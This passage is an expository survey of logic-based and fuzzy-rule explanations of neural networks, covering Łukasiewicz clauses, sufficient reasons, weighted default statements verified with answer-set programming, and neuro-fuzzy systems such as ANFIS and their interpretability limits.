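show the difference. If p and q must be 0 or 1, every choice violates one of them. In Łukasiewicz logic, p = q = 1/2 satisfies all four. In fact, the value 1/2 satisfies every clause with two or more members, so only clauses with a single member can force a variable to be anything else. A program can follow up their consequences and give every remaining variable the value 1/2, which takes linear time.

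But simple clauses can express much less. If two points satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does the point halfway between them. A neuron that computes z = x ⊕ y breaks this rule. Its values for (x, y, z) include (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) but not the midpoint (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), because z should be 1 there. No set of simple clauses can therefore describe this neuron, even with extra variables. Clauses can require z to be at most x + y, but they can't force it to equal min(1, x + y). The easy column of the table therefore covers some rule-based systems but not the exact formula of a typical network.

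Allowing conditions such as "p is at least 1/4" inside the clauses brings back the full difficulty, because these conditions behave like Boolean variables. Inoue and Kozhemiachenko found that this can be avoided if the clauses are in if-then form and no two conditions on the same variable together cover the whole range from 0 to 1, as "at most 2/3" and "at least 1/4" do. The first four questions in the table then have the same complexity classes as for simple clauses. A rule such as "if p is at least 1/2, then q is at most 3/4" is still allowed, and is easier to read than a formula with repeated variables.

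### Sufficient reasons in two-valued explanation

Explaining networks with two-valued logic is similarly hard. Researchers often look for a sufficient reason, which is a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. For an applicant with a debt of 0.6, the debt alone is a sufficient reason for rejection. For the approved applicant with income 0.9, debt 0.2 and record 0.8, a sufficient reason must include all three inputs, since an extreme value of any one would bring the score to 0.

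For a ReLU network, checking whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. To find a reason with no superfluous inputs, one can start from the full set and try to remove each input in turn, which takes one check per input. But finding the smallest reason is harder. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether a multilayer ReLU network's decision has a sufficient reason of at most a given size. For a single neuron, the same problem can be solved in polynomial time.

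Interval explanations are about as hard to compute. A network gives an output for every input, so any non-empty set of ranges is consistent with its formula, and checking an explanation only requires the entailment test, which is in coNP. An algorithm can start from the applicant's exact values and widen each range as far as the guarantee holds. This takes more checks than removing whole inputs, but the answer is more useful. A rejected applicant who is told "your debt was above 0.5" instead of "your debt was 0.6" learns how far the debt has to fall before approval becomes possible.

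Each of these checks is still a verification problem, so large networks remain difficult. *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) compares two ways of encoding a network as logical constraints because logic-based explanations have guarantees of correctness but scale poorly.

### Richer languages

All the logics so far are propositional, so they have a fixed list of variables and no words for "every" or "some". First-order Łukasiewicz logic adds these two words. The degree of "every applicant has high income" is the greatest lower bound of the applicants' individual degrees, and the degree of "some applicant has high income" is their least upper bound.

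With these additions, even unlimited computing time is not enough. Bruno Scarpellini proved in 1962 that no procedure can list all the formulas of first-order Łukasiewicz logic that always have degree 1. So no system of axioms and rules that a computer can check is both correct and complete for this logic. Classical first-order logic has such systems, so a program can eventually list every valid formula, although no program can always recognize an invalid one. First-order Łukasiewicz logic also has a complete system if truth degrees may come from a wider family of structures than the numbers from 0 to 1.

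Description logics are a more modest extension. They express knowledge about categories and relations, and database and web engineers use them for large vocabularies of medical or technical terms. *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (Giordano, 2021) describes a fuzzy version in which individuals belong to categories, and are related to each other, to a degree. Statements can also have minimum degrees. For example, "indebted applicants are risky" could hold to degree at least 0.8. With the Łukasiewicz "if … then", this means that nobody's degree of risk is more than 0.2 below their degree of indebtedness.

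Classical description logics are usually designed so that a program can always decide what follows from a set of statements. Fuzzy versions can lose this property if they allow general inclusions, statements of the form "all C are D" for arbitrary compound categories C and D. Franz Baader and Rafael Peñaloza proved such a result for the product t-norm in 2011, and Marco Cerami and Umberto Straccia did so for the Łukasiewicz t-norm in 2013. Their proofs encode texts as truth degrees, which is possible because the digits of a number between 0 and 1 can represent a text of any length. General inclusions can then force the truth degrees of each individual in an endless chain to encode the next text in a puzzle that no program can always solve.

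This does not affect the formula of a single network, which has a fixed number of inputs and needs no quantifiers. The problem arises when someone combines the network with general knowledge about an unlimited number of individuals. Limiting the truth degrees to a finite set removes the unlimited storage and makes these description logics decidable again. Some work that interprets networks as weighted default statements uses this restriction.

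## Can a network be read as a set of weighted default statements?

A network can be read this way by turning each connection into one statement, which is much simpler than translating the network into a formula. The statements are defaults, meaning they allow exceptions, as "birds fly" does. But there are as many statements as connections, and if the network has hidden layers, nearly every statement involves a unit with no known meaning. So far, the approach has mainly helped people test properties they had already thought of.

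Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2021) proposed the translation in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*. The translation combines fuzzy description logics with a logic of defaults that Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor developed around 1990.

### What makes a bird typical

Their standard example has three defaults about birds:

- typical birds fly, +20
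- typical birds have wings, +50
- typical birds have feathers, +50

A property's weight is how much it counts towards being a typical bird. Reddy flies and has wings and feathers, all to degree 1, so Reddy's total is 20 + 50 + 50 = 120. Opus has wings and feathers but doesn't fly, so Opus's total is 0 + 50 + 50 = 100, which makes Reddy the more typical bird.

Each category has its own weighted defaults, so each ranks individuals differently. The defaults for penguins are that they are birds (+100), they fly (−70) and they are black (+50). Reddy is fully a bird, flies and is red, so Reddy scores 100 − 70 = 30 as a penguin. If Opus is a bird to degree 0.8, is black to degree 0.8 and does not fly, Opus scores 80 + 40 = 120 and is the more typical penguin.

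The typical members of a category are those with the highest degree of membership, provided that this degree is above 0. Reddy has a higher degree of membership in the category of birds than Opus, so Opus is not a typical bird and cannot be a counterexample to "typical birds fly".

A weighted default can be false of a category's typical members. In *A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality*, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2024) give canaries the defaults "are birds" (+100), "are yellow" (+30) and "are red" (+20), and add that nothing is both yellow and red. A yellow bird scores 130 and a red bird 120, so if there are yellow birds, typical canaries are not red, even though "are red" has a positive weight. To learn what typical members are like, one has to work out the consequences of all the defaults together. The same is true of networks,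 where the units' values depend on each other.

### From connections to defaults

In the translation, each unit becomes a category, and an input belongs to that category to the degree that it activates the unit. A connection from unit D to unit C with weight w becomes the default "typical members of C are D, with weight w". The bias becomes a default about a category that contains everything.

For the loan neuron, σ(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1), the list is

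- typical good risks have a high income, +1
- typical good risks have a high debt, −1
- typical good risks have a long record, +1
- typical good risks belong to the category of everything, −1

The applicant with income 0.9, debt 0.2 and record 0.8 gets a total of 0.5, which is what the neuron computes before activation.

What remains is to connect these totals with truth degrees. The strictest of three proposed conditions, φ-coherence, requires that

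degree of x in C = φ(total of x for C),

where φ is the unit's activation function. This is just the equation that defines a neuron, so a trained network automatically satisfies its own list of defaults. Alviano and colleagues also prove the converse: any assignment of degrees that satisfies the condition is a possible state of the network. The list, together with φ, therefore describes the network exactly.

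Two weaker conditions restrict how individuals' degrees are ordered without fixing the degrees themselves. "Faithfulness" requires that an individual with a higher degree always has a higher total, and "coherence" also requires that one with a higher total always has a higher degree. The relaxed loan neuron, σ(x1 − x2 + x3), is faithful but not coherent, because applicants with totals of 1.2 and 1.6 both get degree 1. Giordano introduced faithfulness to cover such activation functions, which never decrease but may be constant in places.

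The translation works for any activation function with values from 0 to 1 because φ is a condition on the truth degrees, not a formula in the language. This includes the sigmoid, which no formula of the earlier logics can express. As in Castro and Trillas's result, the logic itself doesn't explain the shape of the activation function.

### Rounding the truth degrees

*An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) allows only the truth degrees 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 when computing with the defaults. The authors say they do this because fuzzy description logics are undecidable, but a finite set of degrees also lets a search program go through the cases.

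Rounding each unit's output to the nearest permitted degree changes it by at most 1/(2n). With n = 5, the error can reach 0.1. Ties round down, so the loan applicant's score of 0.5 becomes 0.4, which turns an approval into a rejection. Later layers can enlarge the error, as they can with an approximated sigmoid.

Alviano and colleagues prove that the mismatch between the rounded degrees and the rounded activation function shrinks to 0 as n grows. But this result doesn't establish how large n must be for a particular network. A property proved with n = 5 holds for the rounded network, and the original network may behave differently.

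Rounding also changes which inputs count as typical. With exact numbers, the only typical member of a category might be the input with the highest output. With n = 5, every output above 0.9 becomes 1, so several inputs can be typical.

### Checking recorded inputs or proving a general property

The properties people test have the form "typical members of E are F, to degree at least k/n". E is usually an output of the network, and F combines inputs using the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and 1 − x for "not". These connectives don't include addition, so F doesn't show how the network sums its weighted inputs.

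Model checking tests the property on a set of recorded inputs. It runs the network on each input, finds those with the highest degree in E, and looks for counterexamples among them. This takes polynomial time. It needs only the values of the units that appear in the property, so it also works for other kinds of network. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (2021) describes its use on self-organising maps, which group similar inputs.

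Entailment covers every possible input, recorded or not. To check it, Giordano and Theseider Dupré use answer-set programming, in which the programmer states rules and a solver searches for assignments that satisfy them all. Here, an assignment gives every unit a truth degree. The solver looks for the assignments with the highest degree in E and checks whether any of them violates the property.

Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2023), in *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases*, determined exactly how hard this is. For each degree v above 0, their algorithm asks two questions:

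1. Can any input belong to E to degree v?
2. Does any input with that degree violate the property?

It then finds the highest v for which the first answer is "yes" and uses the second answer for that v. With n = 5, this takes ten questions, each in NP. The problem is complete for P^NP[log], the class of problems a program can solve in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of NP questions. The 2022 paper had only placed it in Π₂ᴾ, which is believed to be larger. The problem is hard even if the list contains only defaults.

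### Robots

The first tests of entailment used small networks trained on the MONK's problems, a 1991 benchmark about robots with six features, such as head shape and jacket color. One network had 17 binary inputs, three hidden units and one output. It had learned, with perfect accuracy, to accept robots with a red jacket or with a head and body of the same shape.

The solver confirmed that typical accepted robots satisfy this rule, taking less than 10 seconds for each of n = 1, 3, 5 and 9. It also correctly rejected two stricter rules, each of which left out one of the alternatives. This shows that the method works, but not that it was necessary, since one could run the network on all 432 possible robots.

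A second network, with two hidden units, wrongly rejected some robots. The property "typical rejected robots break the rule" failed for n = 1 but held for n = 5. With n = 1, every output up to 0.5 becomes 0, so all rejected robots count as typical, including the wrongly rejected ones. With n = 5, only outputs up to 0.1 become 0, and the wrongly rejected robots presumably had higher outputs. A report that typical cases follow a rule is therefore hard to interpret without the value of n.

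### Faces

Alviano and colleagues tested larger networks that recognize emotions. Software called OpenFace measured 17 facial muscle movements in each photograph, and these were the network's inputs. The network for model checking had hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 units and chose between four emotions. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.744. With n = 5, the 1,194 test images gave these numbers of counterexamples:

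| Property of typical cases | Typical cases | ≥ 1/5 | ≥ 2/5 | ≥ 3/5 | ≥ 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness: lip corners pulled up | 255 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| Happiness: cheeks raised or lip corners pulled up | 255 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Happiness: cheeks raised and lip corners pulled up | 255 | 6 | 15 | 23 | 98 |
| Surprise: inner brows, outer brows or upper eyelids raised | 294 | 54 | 66 | 79 | 140 |

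The first row shows the benefit of restricting a statement to typical cases. The same statement about all happy faces fails even at 1/5, so a strict rule would have been false. The last row suggests a problem with the network or its inputs, since 54 of the 294 typical surprised faces showed hardly any of the expected movements.

Entailment required a smaller network, with hidden layers of 50 and 25 units, that only separated happiness from other emotions. The network's list had 2,201 defaults. Each of the 17 inputs could take six degrees, which gave about 17 trillion possible combinations.

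One property was that typical happy faces show at least one of four movements: raised inner brows, raised cheeks, pulled-up lip corners or dimples. The solver found within seconds that this fails at 4/5 and proved within minutes that it holds at 1/5. It gave no answer for 2/5 or 3/5 even after hours. With unscaled input intensities, the solver found that the property held at 1/5 and failed at 2/5.

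A stricter property named only the cheeks and lip corners. It held at 3/5 for all 390 typical faces in the test set, but the solver found a counterexample among the other possible inputs. Such a counterexample may be a face nobody could make. In a related test with binary inputs, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Verification and Explanation*, found 4 counterexamples among 1,446 typical cases, none of which occurred in the data. They argue that such exceptions can be acceptable if the data represent the real world well and errors do little harm. That seems reasonable for recognizing smiles, but less so for a safety system that might receive unusual inputs.

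A network with one hidden layer of 8 units reached similar accuracy, and the solver could check its properties in seconds. A small network is therefore worth trying first when the goal is to prove a network's properties.

Combining several findings also takes care. One such step goes from "typical members of C are D" and "typical members of C are E" to "typical members of 'C and D' are E". Alviano and colleagues prove that this step is valid, using the minimum as "and", if the statements hold to degree 1, but it can fail for lower degrees such as 3/5.

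### Larger networks and later work

The 2022 program already had difficulty with 20 binary inputs and 150 defaults. The 2023 paper on complexity introduced better encodings and tested them on ten randomly weighted networks of each size, with a limit of 30 minutes per question. The table gives the results for the best encoding.

| Units | Connections | Solved with 5 truth degrees | Solved with 10 truth degrees |
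|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 580 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 100 | 2,360 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 200 | 9,520 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 400 | 38,240 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

For the largest networks, the solver took about five minutes on average with 5 degrees and seven with 10, counting only the questions it solved. Network size was a poor predictor of whether the solver would finish, so a user can't easily tell in advance whether a question is feasible.

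Other papers extend the logic. *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back* (2021) connects weighted defaults with arguments that support or attack each other to a degree. *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (2024) adds time, and *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) combines weighted defaults with answer-set programs in a two-valued logic.

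### Units without names

The loan neuron's defaults are readable because all its inputs have names. In the smaller emotion network, 2,125 of the 2,201 defaults come from connections and the other 76 from biases. Every connection begins or ends at a hidden unit, and nobody knows what the hidden units stand for, so a typical default would be "typical members of hidden unit 12 have raised cheeks, +0.8".

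In very small networks, one can look for the meaning of a hidden unit. Giordano and Theseider Dupré proved that whenever one hidden unit of the first robot network is most active, the robot's jacket is red or neither its head nor its body is round. But a robot that fits this description doesn't necessarily activate the unit, and many other statements are also true of the unit.

For larger networks, Alviano and colleagues answer that properties can be stated over inputs and outputs only, and that each proven property is part of a global explanation. This is a good but partial answer. A reader can understand "When the network is most confident that a face is happy, the cheeks are raised or the lip corners are pulled up" without knowing about the hidden units. However, the list of defaults then serves only as input for the solver, and the reader never needs to see it.

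The answer also depends on the inputs having names. Here OpenFace supplied them by turning pixels into muscle movements, but its own decisions remain unexplained. Someone must also think of a property to test. Psychologists had already studied which movements go with which emotions, but many applications have no such research.

Finally, statements about typical cases do little to explain borderline ones. An applicant who scores 0.45 and just misses a loan learns almost nothing from a description of typical good risks. *Towards a Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Explainability of Neural Network Models* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, 2022) points out that entailment can also answer questions about a single individual. It suggests studying counterfactual explanations, which would tell the applicant what would have to change.

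## Do fuzzy if-then rules explain what a network does?

Fuzzy if-then rules can explain a small system whose inputs have names, as long as words such as "low" and "high" keep their ordinary meanings. Some kinds of network are exactly equivalent to a set of such rules, but in those rules these words, and even "or", often have meanings that readers would not expect.

### From measurements to a score

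A weighted default connects two categories, while an if-then rule can combine several conditions. It also starts from ordinary measurements instead of truth degrees. Suppose that a bank uses two rules:

- if income is high and debt is low, then the score is 0.9
- if income is low and debt is high, then the score is 0.2

Membership functions turn an applicant's income and debt into truth degrees. A common choice is the Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve exp(−(x − c)²/(2s²)), which is 1 at its center c and falls on both sides, more slowly for a larger width s. In this example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, "high income" is centered at 60 and "low income" at 20, both with width 20. "Low debt" is centered at 0 and "high debt" at 30, both with width 15.

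For an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10, "income is high" is true to degree 0.88 and "debt is low" to degree 0.80. "Income is low" and "debt is high" get 0.32 and 0.41. The system multiplies the degrees within each rule, using the product t-norm, to find how strongly the rule "fires":

- 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.71
- 0.32 × 0.41 = 0.13

The score is the average of the two rules' conclusions, weighted by these firing strengths:

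(0.71 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.2) / (0.71 + 0.13) = 0.79.

This is a Takagi-Sugeno system, named after Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno. Its rules may also end in a formula, such as "the score is 0.5 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt". In the older Mamdani form, rules end in words, such as "the score is good", and a final step turns the combined result into a number. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* that the Takagi-Sugeno form is much more popular in practice because it is simple and flexible.

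The averaging can hide a badly chosen membership function. With the Gaussian above, "income is high" has an absurdly low degree of 0.00004 for someone who earns 150,000 dollars. That person still gets a sensible score of 0.9 with a debt of 10,000 dollars, because the other rule fires even less. A curve that keeps rising, such as a sigmoid, would avoid the absurd degree.

In 1993, Jyh-Shing Roger Jang arranged these calculations as a five-layer neural network, the adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system, or ANFIS. In order, the layers compute the truth degrees, the rules' firing strengths, each rule's share of the total firing strength, each rule's contribution and the sum of the contributions. Training usually alternates between finding the best conclusions for the current membership functions and adjusting those functions to reduce the remaining error. The trained network already consists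 of rules, so it doesn't need a separate step to extract them.

### Radial basis networks

In the same year, Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, showed that an existing kind of network was already a fuzzy system. Each hidden unit of a radial basis function network has a reference point and responds more strongly the closer the input is to it. With two inputs, the response is

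exp(−((x1 − c1)² + (x2 − c2)²)/(2s²)).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so this is the product of two Gaussians, one for each input. The unit's response is therefore the firing strength of the rule "if x1 is near c1 and x2 is near c2".

The equivalence has five conditions:

- there are as many rules as hidden units
- every rule ends in a constant
- the membership functions within a rule are Gaussians of equal width
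- "and" is the product
- both systems combine their results in the same way, by a weighted average or a weighted sum

The bank's rules don't meet the third condition because their widths are 20 and 15, but measuring debt in units of 750 dollars makes the widths equal. Wu and colleagues describe a later version of the theorem, for a more general kind of radial basis network, that allows the widths to differ and the conclusions to depend on the inputs.

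Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, pointed out that training can give the same term different meanings in different rules. Fuzzy rules normally share terms, so "if the temperature is hot and the humidity is dry" and "if the temperature is hot and the humidity is wet" use the same "hot". But in the network each rule has its own hidden unit, and training moves each unit's center separately. Their example started with four rules and four membership functions. After training, the simplest equivalent fuzzy system needed eight membership functions, including two different definitions of "hot".

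Jang replied that the theorem was about the function from inputs to outputs, not about training, and that one can give every rule its own membership functions. This is a good defense of the theorem, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to read the rules. With 50 rules, "hot" could have 50 meanings. Andersen and colleagues suggested keeping the centers on a grid, so that all rules mentioning "hot" change together. This gives each word the same meaning in every rule but leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

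### Sigmoid networks and the "interactive or"

Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, gave an exact translation for networks with a hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. It joins the conditions of each rule with a connective called the "interactive or":

a ∗ b = ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b) + ab).

For the degrees 0.7 and 0.6, this is 0.42/(0.12 + 0.42), or about 0.78.

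The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. The odds of a degree a are a/(1 − a), and the interactive or multiplies them. The odds of 0.7 and 0.6 are 7/3 and 3/2, their product is 7/2, and the degree with these odds is 7/9, which is again 0.78. The odds of sigmoid(t) are e^t, so adding two totals also multiplies their odds. It follows that

sigmoid(w1x1 + w2x2 + b) = sigmoid(w1x1) ∗ sigmoid(w2x2) ∗ sigmoid(b).

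Each hidden neuron therefore becomes one rule, with one condition for each input and one for the bias. The network's output is a weighted sum of how strongly the rules fire. The rules match the network exactly because their membership functions include the sigmoid curve and their connective includes a division. Logics that only add, multiply and clip cannot express a sigmoid.

With the interactive or, degrees above 0.5 in effect count as evidence for the conclusion, degrees below 0.5 count against it, and 0.5 makes no difference. For example, 0.7 and 0.3 cancel out to 0.5, and 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.22, whereas an ordinary "or" never returns less than the larger degree. Independent pieces of evidence combine in the same way in probability theory, if one starts from even odds, so people might find the operation natural if it weren't called an "or".

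The conditions are harder to interpret. If income runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 2, the condition that looks like "income is high" has the degree sigmoid(2x1). This is 0.5 for somebody with no income and 0.88 for somebody with the highest income, so the condition is never clearly false. In another hidden neuron, where income has a weight of 0.4, the degree of the same condition only ranges from 0.5 to 0.6. Each hidden neuron therefore has its own definition of high income, just as the trained radial basis network had two definitions of "hot". In a network with more layers, the rules for later layers would also refer to unnamed neurons instead of income and debt.

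Hostetter and Chi (2025), in *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, call exact transformations between other models and fuzzy systems "more theoretically insightful than practical". Their reasons include that the knowledge may remain obscure, the number of rules may grow exponentially, and the rules may depart from standard fuzzy logic. The interactive-or operator avoids the exponential growth, but the other two objections seem justified.

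### Too many rules

The usual way to set up an ANFIS is to choose a few terms for each input and write a rule for every combination. With ten inputs and three terms for each (low, medium and high), there are 3^10 = 59,049 rules, each with ten conditions. Reading them all at ten seconds per rule would take almost seven days without a break.

Yong, Pei and colleagues (2026) could not train an ordinary ANFIS on two of the five datasets in *KANFIS* for this reason. One was Spambase, a collection of emails with 57 features, where even two terms per feature would give 2^57 rules. Clustering avoids the grid by grouping similar training examples and writing one rule for each group. But every rule still has a condition for each input, and Wu and colleagues warn that the clusters become less valid as the number of inputs grows.

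KANFIS adds truth degrees instead of multiplying them, so its size grows in proportion to the number of inputs. It classified 93.9% of the Spambase emails correctly, compared with 91.8% for a conventional neural network. It also learned rules about the output of a power plant, including this one:

if exhaust vacuum is low and ambient pressure is medium and humidity is high, then add 0.307 × (2.96V + 0.14P + 0.16H),

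where V, P and H are the truth degrees of the three conditions. This "and" is really a weighted sum. If the vacuum condition is fully true and the other two are completely false, the rule still has 91% of its full effect. If only the vacuum condition is false, 9% remains. The rule is almost entirely about vacuum, but a reader who sees only the words would think that all three conditions had to be met.

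Pei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HyperANFIS*, changed the conditions instead. Their system places each rule at a point in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the center, so that many rules can stay far apart. A rule fires according to the distance between its point and the input. On a breast cancer dataset, accuracy rose from 91.5% for ordinary ANFIS to 98.5%. On Spambase the gain was smaller, from 91.2% to 92.5%. (The ordinary ANFIS could evidently be trained on Spambase this time, presumably without a full grid of rules.)

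However, a HyperANFIS rule assigns one truth degree to the whole input rather than one to each feature. The system can convert the rule's point back into ordinary measurements, such as a typical tumor radius, but Pei and colleagues state that these values are not boundaries for the features. The rule amounts to "this case resembles that typical case". This may be a useful explanation, but a reader can't learn from it which measurement was too high.

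Another approach is to keep many rules but use only a few at a time. In a standard Takagi-Sugeno system with Gaussian membership functions, every rule contributes to every output, even if its share is tiny. Hostetter and Chi propose calculating the shares in a way that sets negligible ones to exactly zero. In their example, a network has 2,056 rules, of which perhaps three would be active for a given input. Someone asking about a single decision would then have three rules to read, although the system as a whole would be no easier to understand.

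### When "low" and "high" drift together

Even a short list of rules becomes meaningless if its terms overlap too much. Training adjusts the membership functions only to reduce errors, so "low" and "high" can end up covering many of the same values.

Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, measured this on nine datasets with inputs scaled to the range from 0 to 1. Their measure of how distinguishable two neighboring terms are is

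√((difference between centers)² + (difference between widths)²).

The target value was 0.5, but ordinary ANFIS with five rules scored only 0.08 to 0.16. For example, if two Gaussian terms have centers 0.11 apart and widths of 0.25, each is true to degree 0.91 where the other is true to degree 1. If the terms were "low income" and "high income", an income that was high to degree 1 would also be low to degree 0.91.

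Their remedy, X-ANFIS, adds a step to each round of training. After the usual adjustments for accuracy, it moves the centers of neighboring terms towards the target separation. It also replaces the Gaussians with Cauchy curves, which have longer tails, because training with narrow Gaussians was unstable. On data from a power plant, a Gaussian system that started with a width of 0.0625 ended with an R² of almost −4, while the Cauchy system reached 0.94. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.)

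X-ANFIS reached a score of 0.50 on all nine datasets. On eight of them, R² fell by at most 0.02 compared with ordinary ANFIS, and on one of these it rose from 0.95 to 0.98. On the ninth, which covers airfoil noise, R² fell from 0.56 to 0.43. Simply adding a penalty for overlap to the training objective worked much worse. On the power plant data, it produced scores above 0.25 only when R² dropped below 0.8.

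These results suggest that making the terms clearer usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but the measure overstates how clear the terms are. The experiments were designed to keep all centers between 0 and 1, so the gaps between five neighboring centers can average at most 0.25. An average score of 0.50 must come partly from differences in width. A narrow curve inside a wide one can score well, but the two don't correspond to "low" and "high". Khaled and colleagues also found that with 50 rules, keeping the terms distinguishable means either leaving parts of the range uncovered or giving up meaningful terms.

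The words in fuzzy rules are more likely to keep their meaning after training if there are few inputs and people know what to look for. Zanineli, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Neural Network Performance and Interpretability of Quantum Wavefunction Probability Predictions*, trained an ANFIS to predict where the electron of a hydrogen molecule ion is likely to be, using two coordinates as inputs. The learned Gaussians were centered near the ion's two protons, so a physicist could recognize them. The ANFIS had about 40 parameters and reached an R² of 0.95, while a conventional network with 2,305 parameters reached 0.99. The ANFIS made its largest errors at the peaks, where the electron is most likely to be.

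### Fitting rules to an existing network

A surrogate leaves the original network in place. Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis (2026), in *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime*, built a local one for a network that predicts whether parts of a ship's gas turbine have degraded. The data came from a simulation of a naval frigate. For each case that someone asks about, the method collects similar cases and the network's predictions for them. It then fits a small fuzzy decision tree, in which a case can partly follow several branches, and reads each path through the tree as a rule. For a degraded compressor, the rules were

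- if exhaust pressure is low, then the compressor is degraded
- if exhaust pressure is medium and the compressor's outlet temperature is medium or high, then the compressor is degraded

The network ends in a layer of fuzzy rules, but these are about unnamed internal features. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues therefore needed the separate tree to get rules about pressure and temperature.

The terms overlap heavily. "Low" exhaust pressure runs from 1.0475 to 1.0505 bar, "medium" from 1.0485 to 1.0515, and "high" from 1.0495 to 1.0525, so a pressure of 1.050 bar is in all three ranges. The method also sets these ranges from the lowest and highest values among the similar cases, so "low" can cover different pressures in the next explanation. An engineer would need to see the numbers along with the words.

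The network had an AUC of 0.99, meaning it had a 99% chance of ranking a random degraded case above a random healthy one, but this does not measure the quality of the rules. Each rule has a confidence, which measures the degree to which the network puts the cases the rule applies to in the class the rule gives. Confidence ranged from 0.85 to 1 for the four rules in the two published examples. To test the explanations more generally, the researchers generated artificial data in which exactly three features mattered, and the tree's features agreed with the true ones by more than 90% on average. They did not report the trees' overall fidelity on the naval data or test the rules with engineers.

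*Fuzzy Logic Function as a Post-hoc Explanator of the Nonlinear Classifier* (Klimo and Králik, 2024) reports a surrogate with perfect fidelity for a much larger network. The network first turns an image into internal features. Its final layers then decide which of ten digits, or ten kinds of clothing, the image shows, and the surrogate imitates only this decision.

The method gives each feature a truth degree for the statement "this feature must be present". A degree above 2/3 counts as "present", a degree below 1/3 counts as "absent", and the method ignores features in between. It stores the resulting pattern of present and absent features for each training image, together with a class. To score a new image against a stored pattern, the surrogate takes the minimum of how well the individual features fit. It then chooses the class of the pattern with the maximum score.

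Klimo and Králik compared five sources for the truth degrees. One was the features' own values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The other four were estimates of each feature's importance, each made by a different method that works backwards through the network. The table shows how often the surrogate agreed with the network, averaged over ten training runs.

| Source of the truth degrees | Digits | Clothing |
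|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 99.20% | 91.83% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 98.35% | 93.38% |
| Saliency maps | 99.47% | 98.33% |
| Guided backpropagation | 99.79% | 99.59% |
| DeconvNet | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The perfect match is less impressive than it looks, because the importance scores come from the network the surrogate is supposed to imitate. Klimo and Králik compute them for "the selected neuron we want to explain". If that neuron is the output neuron for the class the network chose, the scores can reveal the network's answer before the surrogate computes anything.

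DeconvNet is especially vulnerable to this. It works backwards from the chosen neuron and sets every negative value to zero along the way. If the final layers are ordinary ReLU layers, the result depends only on their weights and on which neuron was chosen, not on the image. Every picture that the network classifies as a sneaker would then get the same truth degrees, and ten stored patterns, one for each class, would be enough to reproduce all its decisions. Counting the different patterns stored for each class would show whether this happened. Guided backpropagation and saliency maps take the image into account in such layers, and their match was slightly worse.

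The feature values don't depend on the network's decision, so they are a fairer test. Using them, the surrogate disagreed with the network on about one in 12 clothing images. It may also have needed a very long formula, since each of the 60,000 training images can add a pattern.

Klimo and Králik acknowledge two further limits. The features are internal to the network, so the explanation is incomplete until someone explains them too. The surrogate also cannot detect the network's mistakes, because it is designed to agree with the network. Like other formulas built from minimum and maximum, the surrogate can't add up the effects of several features.

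### Are fuzzy systems explainable by nature?

Optimists say fuzzy rules are easy to understand because they are close to natural language. In an example from *Counterfactual rule generation for fuzzy rule-based classification systems*, a Mamdani system's explanation for classifying a flower as Iris setosa is that its sepals and petals are all low in length and width. The abstract of a plenary talk, *Interactive Natural Language Technology for Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, claims that even non-experts find interpretable fuzzy models easy to understand.

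*Paving the way to explainable Artificial Intelligence with fuzzy modeling* says that fuzzy models were originally meant to be easy to understand, but that this can't be taken for granted because it requires careful design. *Explainable Fuzzy Systems*, a 2021 book by Jose Maria Alonso Moral and co-authors, describes how to design interpretable systems and treats the tools that describe their results in pictures and sentences as an additional step. A fuzzy system can be easy to understand if someone has designed it that way, but an ANFIS trained only for accuracy has not been.

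Mendel and Bonissone (2021) argued in *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems* that quoting a fuzzy system's if-then rules is not a valid way to explain its output. This objection also applies to well-designed systems. They said one should instead present the conditions of a small set of rules as symptoms of the output. With the bank's rules, for example, it would be wrong to say "the score is 0.79 because income is high and debt is low", since that rule gives 0.9. The 0.79 comes from both rules, with shares of about 84% and 16%.

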